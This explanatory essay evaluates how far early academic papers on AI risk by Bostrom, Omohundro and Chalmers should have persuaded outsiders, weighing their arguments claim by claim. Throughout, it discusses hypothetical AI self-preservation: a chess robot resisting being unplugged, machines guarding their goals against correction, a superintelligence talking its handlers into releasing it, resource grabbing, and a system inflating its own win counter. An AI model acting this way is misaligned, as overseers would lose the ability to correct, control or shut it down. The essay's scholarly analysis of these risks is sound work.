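# How much early academic papers on AI risk by Bostrom, Omohundro and Chalmers should have persuaded outsiders

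## The claims an outsider had to judge, and where they were being argued

Between 2002 and 2010, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published four papers that defended parts of one argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The argument was that people will probably build machines more intelligent than themselves, that those machines will pursue goals that might not match any human's, and that the result could be the end of humanity. Bostrom classed this as an existential risk, which he defined as a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

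Few academics wrote about the argument at the time. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) remarked that most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute. He guessed that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off. Most of the advocates were writing on blogs and mailing lists, but a few people with academic records had published papers on their side. A careful outsider around 2010, with no training in AI or philosophy, could not easily tell how much weight to give those papers, and did not have the evidence from later progress in AI that shows how the claims have fared.

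### Mailing lists, blogs and an institute

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991 as the discussion list of the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a searchable archive, names Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's members. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, became the central figure in the forums that followed. The SL4 ("Shock Level Four") list, which dealt with superintelligent machines and existential risks, sent its first email on 6 February 2000. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main author. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well. Most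 of these dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. On its tax forms up to 2006, the Institute stated that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders at first meant to build the machine as well as warn about it. On later forms it put more weight on safety and on fostering a community of researchers. In its own review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Institute, then abbreviated SIAI, called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". That is a fair reason to want testimony from elsewhere, but not to think the claims false. The forums did contain real disagreement. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued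 at length on Overcoming Bias about how abruptly a machine could improve itself, and Hanson expected much more gradual improvement than Yudkowsky did.

### How much of the argument began there

A large part of the argument about AI risk did not come mainly from mailing lists, blogs and self-published web pages, although outsiders often heard it described roughly that way.

The argument that human-level machines would lead to vastly superhuman ones dates from the 1960s at the latest. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called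 an "intelligence explosion". Irving John Good was a statistician with posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and he based the paper on talks going back to October 1962. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Institute, begins its statement of the Institute's case with Good's proposal.

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the whole sentence, while Chalmers stops just before the condition. Even so, Good's 1965 paper is hardly a warning. It opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Only about four of its more than fifty pages cover ultraintelligent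 machines and their value, and much of the rest is a theory of how assemblies of brain cells handle meaning.

Others gave warnings, and so did Good at other times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, Good (1959) allowed that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good had noticed that switching off the power might not work, since a clever machine could first arrange for robots to replace its human operators. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem of goals in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reasoned that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it has finished. In that case they need to make certain beforehand that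 the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's examples include a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine that learns to fight nuclear war from war games with badly chosen rules and wins on points even though the nation does not survive.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, collected many more such passages, all of which a diligent outsider could have found two years earlier. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that people could not keep a superintelligence confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times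 more slowly than they do. He wrote the paper at a university mathematics department for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

This history is easy to overrate. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled the list, and he was looking for people who had raised the idea, so the list omits anyone who considered it and was unconvinced. When a reader commented that he was cherry-picking, Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, and the exchange produced no names. The idea's age also doesn't show that it had been scrutinised for long. Chalmers says Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time". The older literature does establish that the intelligence explosion and the worry about misdirected machines did not originate in an internet subculture.

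The forums contributed sustained work on goal design. Good and Wiener had each said, in a sentence or two, that the machine must have the right purpose. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote about 280 pages on how to give it one. He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans and that act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine staying limited or believing something false, because it would fail as the machine improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. On these assumptions, safety depends almost entirely on the machine's goals.

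Yudkowsky spent much of the text arguing against the danger as films portray it. He argued that evolution made humans selfish, and that a machine would have no reason to rebel merely because a person in its place would. He catalogued more mundane failures, such as an honest mistake about what the programmers wanted, or a "subgoal stomp", in which a means to the goal displaces the goal. He also considered a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve a problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He replied that everyone who hears the story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so a machine that fully understood the judgement they were using might avoid that behaviour.

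The Institute published this work itself, and Yudkowsky drew its list of frequent questions from years of mailing-list discussion, so "forum-born" is an accurate label. The work was also unstable, because Yudkowsky later described most of his writing from before 2002 as obsolete, as Burden and colleagues note.

### Six claims

People in 2010 tended to accept or reject "the Singularity" as a lump. It contains at least six separate claims.

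1. Human-level AI is likely within a century or so.
2. Superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, would soon follow.
3. Its goals need not be humane. This is a claim about what is possible: great intelligence does not guarantee decent aims.
4. It would by default act in ways dangerous to people. This is a claim about what is likely, and it could be false even if claim 3 is true, for instance if builders nearly always got the goals right or if most errors turned out to be harmless.
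5. The chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on. How large that is depends on the stakes and on the cost of acting, as well as on the probability.
6. The Singularity Institute's programme was a good response.

Informed people accepted some of these claims without accepting others. In 1965, Good was sure there would be an intelligence explosion and wanted the machine that would start it built soon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and Burden and colleagues describe him as far more optimistic than Vinge about controlling it. Moravec agreed that such machines were a threat but wanted to build them anyway, because he thought a culture without them would eventually fall to a plague or an asteroid.

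Forecasters had a poor record of putting dates on Claim 1. Chalmers lists several predictions: Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which had already passed, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the young Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021. Chalmers himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the probability of its arriving before 2100 above one half. A missed date counts against the forecaster's method more than against the claim that human-level AI will arrive within a century, though an outsider could reasonably be somewhat tired of such predictions.

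Claim 6 is the most separate from the others, because someone could believe claims 1 to 5 and still prefer regulation, university research, or giving up the technology altogether. Samuel Butler proposed roughly the last of these in 1863, when he called for the destruction of every machine. Yudkowsky compared policies, marking regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for the safer technologies with a plus. An outsider could take the danger seriously without agreeing with that scoring, but a donor needed a view on it before giving money.

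### Judging from outside

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Good belonged to the Bayesian school of statistics, whose members treat probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in. According to a Gizmodo article about him, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because if he had started at zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, not even God's appearance. Likewise, no evidence could have persuaded an outsider who began by giving AI catastrophe a probability of zero.

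How much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone in a windowless office wonders whether it is raining, and a colleague walks in with an umbrella. If the colleague brings an umbrella on nine wet days in ten and on three dry days in ten, the ratio is three, and the office worker should become noticeably more confident that it is raining. If the colleague brings one every day, the ratio is one, and the office worker's confidence should not change.

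The more often respectable papers defend startling claims that are false, the less one such paper should persuade an outsider.

An outsider would use this kind of evidence because checking the argument directly took a lot of work. *Creating Friendly AI* alone has a glossary of more than forty pages, and a newcomer who works through it and finds no error has learned little, since newcomers often miss the errors in clever arguments. People in that position rely on credibility signals, which are facts about who supports or publishes a claim. The signal at issue here is academic uptake, which means that scholars with standing outside the forums publish on the argument, cite it or answer it. It appeals partly because of peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Reviewers judge whether the work is competent and worth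 printing, not whether its conclusion is true, and in philosophy they routinely pass papers that contradict one another.

Besides these signals, an outsider could examine the arguments themselves. Good's reasoning fits in a paragraph, and a patient reader can see where it might fail, for example in assuming that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design machines. Chalmers set the argument out in numbered premises so that opponents could see what they would have to deny.

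The four papers, none of them an assessment of the Institute's programme (claim 6), were these:

- **2002:** Bostrom, *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*. Defines existential risk and includes badly programmed superintelligence in a catalogue of ways humanity might end.
- **2003:** Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Argues that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, with a machine devoted to making paperclips as the example.
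- **2008:** Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*. Argues that capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these "drives".
- **2010:** Chalmers, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Examines the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise, then asks how people might constrain the outcome and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer.

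## What Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 supported

*Existential Risks*, which Bostrom published in 2002, described a category of danger and listed about twenty ways it might come about. Superintelligent AI is a small part of that list. Most of his early reasoning about why superintelligence might be dangerous is in a six-page paper he published on that subject alone the following year.

### The worst category of risk

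Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A risk is endurable if the people it strikes can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. He gave an example of each combination except risks that are both global and terminal.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Car theft | Death |
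| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of potential. If people survived for a million years but never developed much more advanced technology, that would count as an existential disaster.

Bostrom also used "risk" in a subjective sense. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but he still counted the first test as an existential risk, because people at the time had some reason for doubt. His list can therefore include dangers that no one has shown to be physically possible.

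Bostrom's main point about existential risks is that people cannot learn to manage them by trial and error. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and reactor failures by living through them and then changing their habits and rules. Nobody can do that after extinction, so people have to take and fund any precautions while the disaster is still hypothetical. He adds that people may fear such disasters too little because they have never seen one, and that markets will probably undersupply protection because everyone benefits from it no matter who pays.

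This reasoning is sound, but because it requires no premise about computers, it cannot help an outsider decide whether AI belongs in the category. It applies equally to any end-of-the-world scenario that nobody can completely rule out.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose.
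- **Crunches:** people survive but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things that people value.

Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, so they rely on transhumanist hopes. A reader who does not share those hopes can still worry about the fourth category, bangs.

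### Fourth on the list

Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, because someone might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second. The third was the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation that somebody will shut down. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of engineered viruses. Bostrom discussed it in a single paragraph of fewer than a hundred words.

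In that paragraph Bostrom wrote that the builders of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, provided its intellect made it powerful enough. His example, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001, is a machine that uses up the solar system to work on a mathematics problem, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis. He gave no reason to think the mistake likely, and he assumed the machine would be powerful enough.

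AI also appears among the shrieks. A flawed superintelligence might take over and pursue its faulty goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on everyone. An uploaded human mind might improve itself repeatedly until nobody could compete with it. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability, so AI's fourth place among the bangs somewhat understates his concern. He thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war, the scenario familiar from films.

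The paper discussed nanotechnology at much greater length than AI. Bostrom explained why destructive replicators looked easier to build than defences against them, why an arms race might follow, and when a country might be justified in attacking another to stop one. An outsider who used the paper to set priorities would have worried more about nanotechnology than about AI.

Some readers must have found the simulation entry silly and trusted the rest of the ranking less because of it. Bostrom expected that reaction, and replied that we should judge such possibilities by reasons rather than "untutored intuition", and that it would be dishonest to leave this one out unless somebody had refuted the argument for it.

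### The 25% figure

Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it "would be misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

The figure is mostly one thoughtful person's judgement rather than the result of a calculation. Bostrom described a direct method, giving each kind of disaster a probability and adding them up, but he only ranked the disasters. He also discussed several indirect arguments, most of which, by his own account, settle little. The absence of visible aliens might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, but he concluded that, given what biologists know, we cannot infer very much from it. He thought that a well-known argument for early extinction, based on our place in the order of human births, did not apply to our actual situation. He found the evidence on whether people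 misjudge risks ambiguous. He did see the argument about simulations as grounds for pessimism, though a cautious outsider would be reluctant to rely on it.

The 25% figure also covers everything on Bostrom's list, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and a world government that halts progress. He set no date by which the disaster would have to happen, and he did not say how much of the 25% came from AI, so someone could accept the figure and still think AI's share was tiny. He also argued that even if the probability were only about 1%, the subject would merit very serious attention, given what is at stake. A sceptic could accept this weaker claim much more easily, but it too is about existential risks as a group.

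### The paper on superintelligence

The next year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had space only for "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". That is a fair description, since most of the ideas get a paragraph each, but together they make an argument.

Bostrom began with timing, citing his own earlier work, Kurzweil and Moravec for the view that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades. His own claim was more modest: there was no good reason to treat the chance of it arriving within the lifetime of some people then alive as negligible. He thought reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days rather than years. He offered little support for this beyond remarking that such a machine could design better hardware and improve its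 own source code.

Next he argued that it might be better to regard a superintelligence as an autonomous agent than as a mere tool. He thought a system that can think about only a narrow set of problems might be a tool, but a general superintelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans. This step has a gap, because a system can make plans without acting on them. A navigation program plans routes without driving the car, and a much more capable planner might also wait for instructions. Bostrom did not argue that builders would want machines that act by themselves, though they may well want them.

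He then wrote that, although people are rarely willing slaves, such an agent could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to be free. It could also have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake and gives a machine this goal. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this because the factories serve its goal, not because it hates anyone or has broken down. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence gives us a world that we would now call desirable but that lacks things essential to human flourishing.

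The paperclip example supports claim 3, that a superintelligence's goals need not be humane. That claim is only about what is possible, so a coherent example is strong evidence for it. The example is much weaker evidence that a disaster is likely, because no team would set out to build a paperclip maximiser, and Bostrom did not explain how competent people would end up with one, or how often.

Bostrom also thought the first superintelligence would plausibly be very powerful, and that perhaps no rival could stop it. Confining it to an isolated computer with only a text link might fail, because it might persuade its handlers to let it out. If so, almost everything depends on the goal it starts with. He recommended the goal of friendliness towards people and probably towards many other sentient creatures.

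### Whether a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom's most careful argument is that a rational agent would not change its top goal. Suppose an agent whose top goal is X considers turning itself into one that wants Y instead. It judges that option, like any other, by the goal it has now. An agent that wants Y will probably do less to bring about X, so it rejects the change. Similarly, a woman whose one aim is to preserve a forest would refuse a drug that made her want to sell the timber, even if she knew she would be happy afterwards.

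Bostrom used this mainly as reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly can be relied on not to make itself unfriendly deliberately. But the same reasoning applies to any goal. It explains why the paperclip maximiser would resist every attempt to change its aim, as he had already supposed. If the builders give a machine the wrong goal, they may not be able to correct it.

Bostrom limited the argument to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He accepted that it need not apply to people, who have competing drives and ideals and often no identifiable top goal. He took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with such a goal structure, but did not predict that designers would do so. A machine with goals as mixed as a person's might drift away from friendliness, or people might persuade it to give up making paperclips,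 and the argument gives no basis for predicting which.

Even when the condition holds, the argument covers only deliberate changes, and a machine that rewrites its own code could damage its goals by mistake. The argument also requires a goal that concerns the future, because an agent that cares only about finishing today's calculation has no reason to protect what it will want tomorrow.

Bostrom later recognised, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that some agents would also have good reasons to change their goals. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Its existing goals might include satisfying other agents' preferences about what it wants, or becoming more compassionate. It might also drop a part of its goals that it would almost never use, to save storage space. A careful reader could have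 thought of these exceptions in 2003. Even with these exceptions, the argument supports a strong tendency in a certain kind of machine, but this is a weaker claim than his 2003 wording, "This point is elementary", suggested.

### "As soon as possible"

Although Bostrom's 2003 paper includes the paperclip story, he concluded in it that we would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible". He had already written in 2002 that getting it early was desirable.

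His reason was the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If superintelligence is feasible, he expected someone to build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks anyway. A superintelligence built first could protect us from advanced nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Under Bostrom's order, with superintelligence first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is higher, at 28%.

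But the calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra years to cut its risk from 20% to 10%, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The total risk would then be 19%, and waiting would be slightly better. Bostrom said that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He did not consider how much safer it might become if people had more time to work on the problem, although he acknowledged the issue with the words "with great care".

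The advice at least gave outsiders less reason to suspect that Bostrom was hostile to the technology and looking for reasons to stop it, since he expected it to help cure disease and end poverty. The advice also meant that someone could accept everything he wrote about the danger and still conclude that AI research should go faster.

### Which claims the papers argued for

The six claims set out earlier fare very differently in the two papers.

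| Claim | 2002 paper | 2003 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is likely within a century or so | Assumes it, citing others | Cites others; argues only that the chance of superintelligence within some living people's lifetimes is not negligible |
| 2. Superintelligence would soon follow | Assumes it for AI; sketches a feedback loop for uploaded minds | Asserts it, with brief reasons |
| 3. Its goals need not be humane | Gives one example | Argues for it |
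| 4. It would by default be dangerous | Leaves it alone, beyond saying a mistake might happen | Leaves the likelihood alone; argues that a mistake would be hard to undo |
| 5. The risk is large enough to act on | Argues it for all existential risks together | Argues that even a small chance of superintelligence soon deserves serious thought |
| 6. The Singularity Institute's programme was a good response | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, though Bostrom too wanted a friendly top goal |

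The papers give the most support to claim 3, which many people would have accepted after a few minutes' thought. They give little support to claim 4. An outsider who already accepted that machines could have strange goals would have found little reason in either paper to think that they probably would.

### What Bostrom wrote later

Bostrom filled in some of these gaps after 2010. In *The Superintelligent Will* he developed the paperclip point into the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition let him answer philosophers who think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Even if they are right, a machine could be extremely good at these skills and lack whatever else full rationality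 requires. He added that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

Bostrom's second thesis in the same paper came closer to claim 4. He argued that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival, better technology and more resources, and he credited Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea. Even a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Bostrom acknowledged that rival agents of similar power would complicate this reasoning in ways nobody fully understood.

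His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and reached a much larger audience. In a hostile talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the speaker described the book as a synthesis of "the alarmist view of AI". Bostrom ended the book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an "impersonal and secular perspective". His website now describes *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as arguing for solving "what is now called the AI alignment problem" before anyone creates superintelligence. That reasonably summarizes the paper's phrase "with great care" but leaves out "as soon as possible".

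He has since returned to that half of the advice. In 2025 he told the *London Standard* that "It's all happening now" (Al-Sibai 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). Early the next year, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine.

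His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if *x* is below about 97%. The 97% is a break-even point, not an estimate of the danger, and it depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be about 33%.

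In his fuller models, the risk falls as safety research progresses, a possibility the 2003 argument left out. For many settings of these models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the finished system. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but wrote that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026) put it more bluntly in a heading in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, which said that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

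These results come from counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom had noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead. He called the question of whether a good future has to include them a profound problem about value and left it unresolved. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to repeat the analysis with the aim of minimising existential risk, but had put that off for "future work (which might never get done)".

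## What Omohundro's 2008 paper supported

Bostrom's two papers gave little reason to believe claim 4, that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default. Omohundro (2007) tried to supply a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals, protect themselves from harm and gather resources, even if their goals look harmless. He posted the paper online in November 2007 and published it in conference proceedings the following February.

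Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper is therefore about what to expect if builders take no special precautions. Someone could accept all of it and still think the precautions will be easy.

### From a goal to a utility function

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute March 2008 presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the system was built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

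Once such a system is capable enough, it can change its own software or hardware. The benefit of a better learning method lasts as long as the system does, and so does the harm from an accidental change to its goals. Omohundro concluded that these systems would improve themselves, but would first model their own workings carefully and spell out exactly what their goals are. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system that stood to gain from it would look for ways around the ban.

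This reasoning explains why a system would have a motive to improve itself, but it doesn't show that the system could do so. For example, a program that would benefit enormously from a better search method might never find one.

Goals are harder to spell out when there are several. A robot meant to play both chess and checkers has to decide which to play now. Economists describe such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for more desirable ones. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to end up with an explicit utility function and to maximise its expected value.

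### What the expected utility theorem proves

He based this on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and others later extended. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she will pay $100 to move to a city she prefers. Starting in Chicago, she pays to go to New York, pays again to go to Memphis, and pays a third time to go back to Chicago. She is back where she started, $300 poorer, and would still pay to go to New York again. Omohundro called an agent exploited if it loses resources in this way without getting anything it values in return.

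No utility function fits her preferences. Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. The standard version of the theorem rules out such cases with four conditions on preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
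- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of some other outcome into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A traveller without circular preferences might give Memphis a utility of 1 and Chicago 0. If she is indifferent between New York for certain and a 60% chance of Memphis with a 40% chance of Chicago, then New York's utility is 0.6. She should give up New York for a 70% chance of Memphis with a 30% chance of Chicago, because that gamble's expected utility is 0.7.

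That much is mathematics, and nobody disputes it. Omohundro also predicted how real systems will behave. Competitors in a market, or in evolution, exploit only the irrationalities they happen to find. He thought a self-improving machine would look for all of its own weaknesses in advance and remove them whenever doing so did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

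This prediction could fail, because the traveller goes round in circles only if someone keeps selling her tickets and she never looks ahead. If she saw where the trades were leading, she could stop in New York, having paid $100 for a city she prefers to Chicago, and keep her odd preferences without being exploited. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, spelled out the argument that advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser to avoid exploitation, and concluded that it fails. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of the argument, although he assumes maximisation in his own analysis because that is standard in the field.

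More basically, the theorem restricts how preferences fit together but not what is preferred. A machine that assigns its highest utility to being off can meet all four conditions. Even the traveller's route makes sense if she values driving rather than being in any particular city. To conclude from the theorem that a machine would protect itself, Omohundro needed a premise about the machine's goals.

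### The chess robot

In Omohundro's best-known example, a robot's utility depends only on the number of chess games it wins. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and its operator is about to unplug it. If it allows this, it wins no more games. If it resists, it has an even chance of success but loses time in which it could have won 10 games. Its expected number of wins is then 0.5 × 990, or 495, so it resists. It would resist even with a 1% chance of success, since an expected 9.9 wins is better than none.

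The argument does not require the robot to fear death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the logic and explaining it to friends, while some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue.

The robot would also acquire resources such as space, energy and matter, because more of them would help with almost any goal. It has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts in getting them, and Omohundro compared it to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

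Builders might prevent this by adding a penalty to the utility function. Suppose defying the operator lowers the robot's utility by the value of 600 wins. Resisting then has an expected utility of 495 − 600, or −105, which is worse than allowing the shutdown. Omohundro could agree, since this is one way of counteracting a drive. But a robot that expected to win a million games would resist despite the same penalty, so a precaution that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. Omohundro did not estimate how often builders would get this right.

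Builders might also try to give a machine a goal that depends on what people ask. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when its owner asks. A machine might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop.

### When a machine would change its goals

Omohundro expected a rational machine to protect its utility function, for the same reason that Bostrom had given in 2003. He granted three exceptions:

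- A machine's utility might depend on the contents of its own stored utility function, in which case changing the contents could be the best way to score well. He thought nobody was likely to want such a system.
- A machine might delete unused parts of its utility function to save storage, as Bostrom also noted in 2012. Omohundro thought this was unlikely too.
- A machine in a conflict might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let its opponent see this, as a deterrent. He credited this exception to Carl Shulman.

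The deterrence case matters because the same reasoning could lead a machine to become friendlier. A paperclip maximiser might get more paperclips by truly adopting some of its makers' goals if they could inspect its code and would otherwise switch it off.

Omohundro also discussed how a system could cheat itself. If the chess robot's goal is to maximise the number in a register that counts its wins, it can increase the number without playing. He proposed defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, and he expected systems with such goals to guard their measurements against corruption.

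### Whether an AI has to have goals

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different problem in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 explanation of why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He pointed out that Omohundro's introduction defines an artificial intelligence as something with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky doubted that advanced AI had to have such goals, so he thought Omohundro had assumed the point in dispute.

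The objection applies equally to Bostrom's 2003 paper, since a system can make plans without acting on them. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and one that carries out its plans an agent. He gave Google Maps as an example of a tool and thought practically all software up to that time could work this way. Such a program has no reason to trick anybody or to keep itself switched on.

Some people replied to Karnofsky that AI would come from programs rewriting their own code, which would inevitably produce agents. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. Others replied that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought the remedy would then be to stop reckless launches, and that a theory of friendly goals would do little good because reckless builders would ignore it. That is a fair point about the Institute's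 programme (claim 6), but it does not make the agents any less dangerous.

The objection is correct about the paper, and an outsider could have made it in 2010 from the introduction alone. It makes Omohundro's conclusion conditional, so that if people build systems that pursue goals by themselves, we should expect those systems to have these drives. Developers have since gone a long way towards building such systems. As Tarsney describes, they place language models inside larger systems that plan, act and adjust to feedback, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

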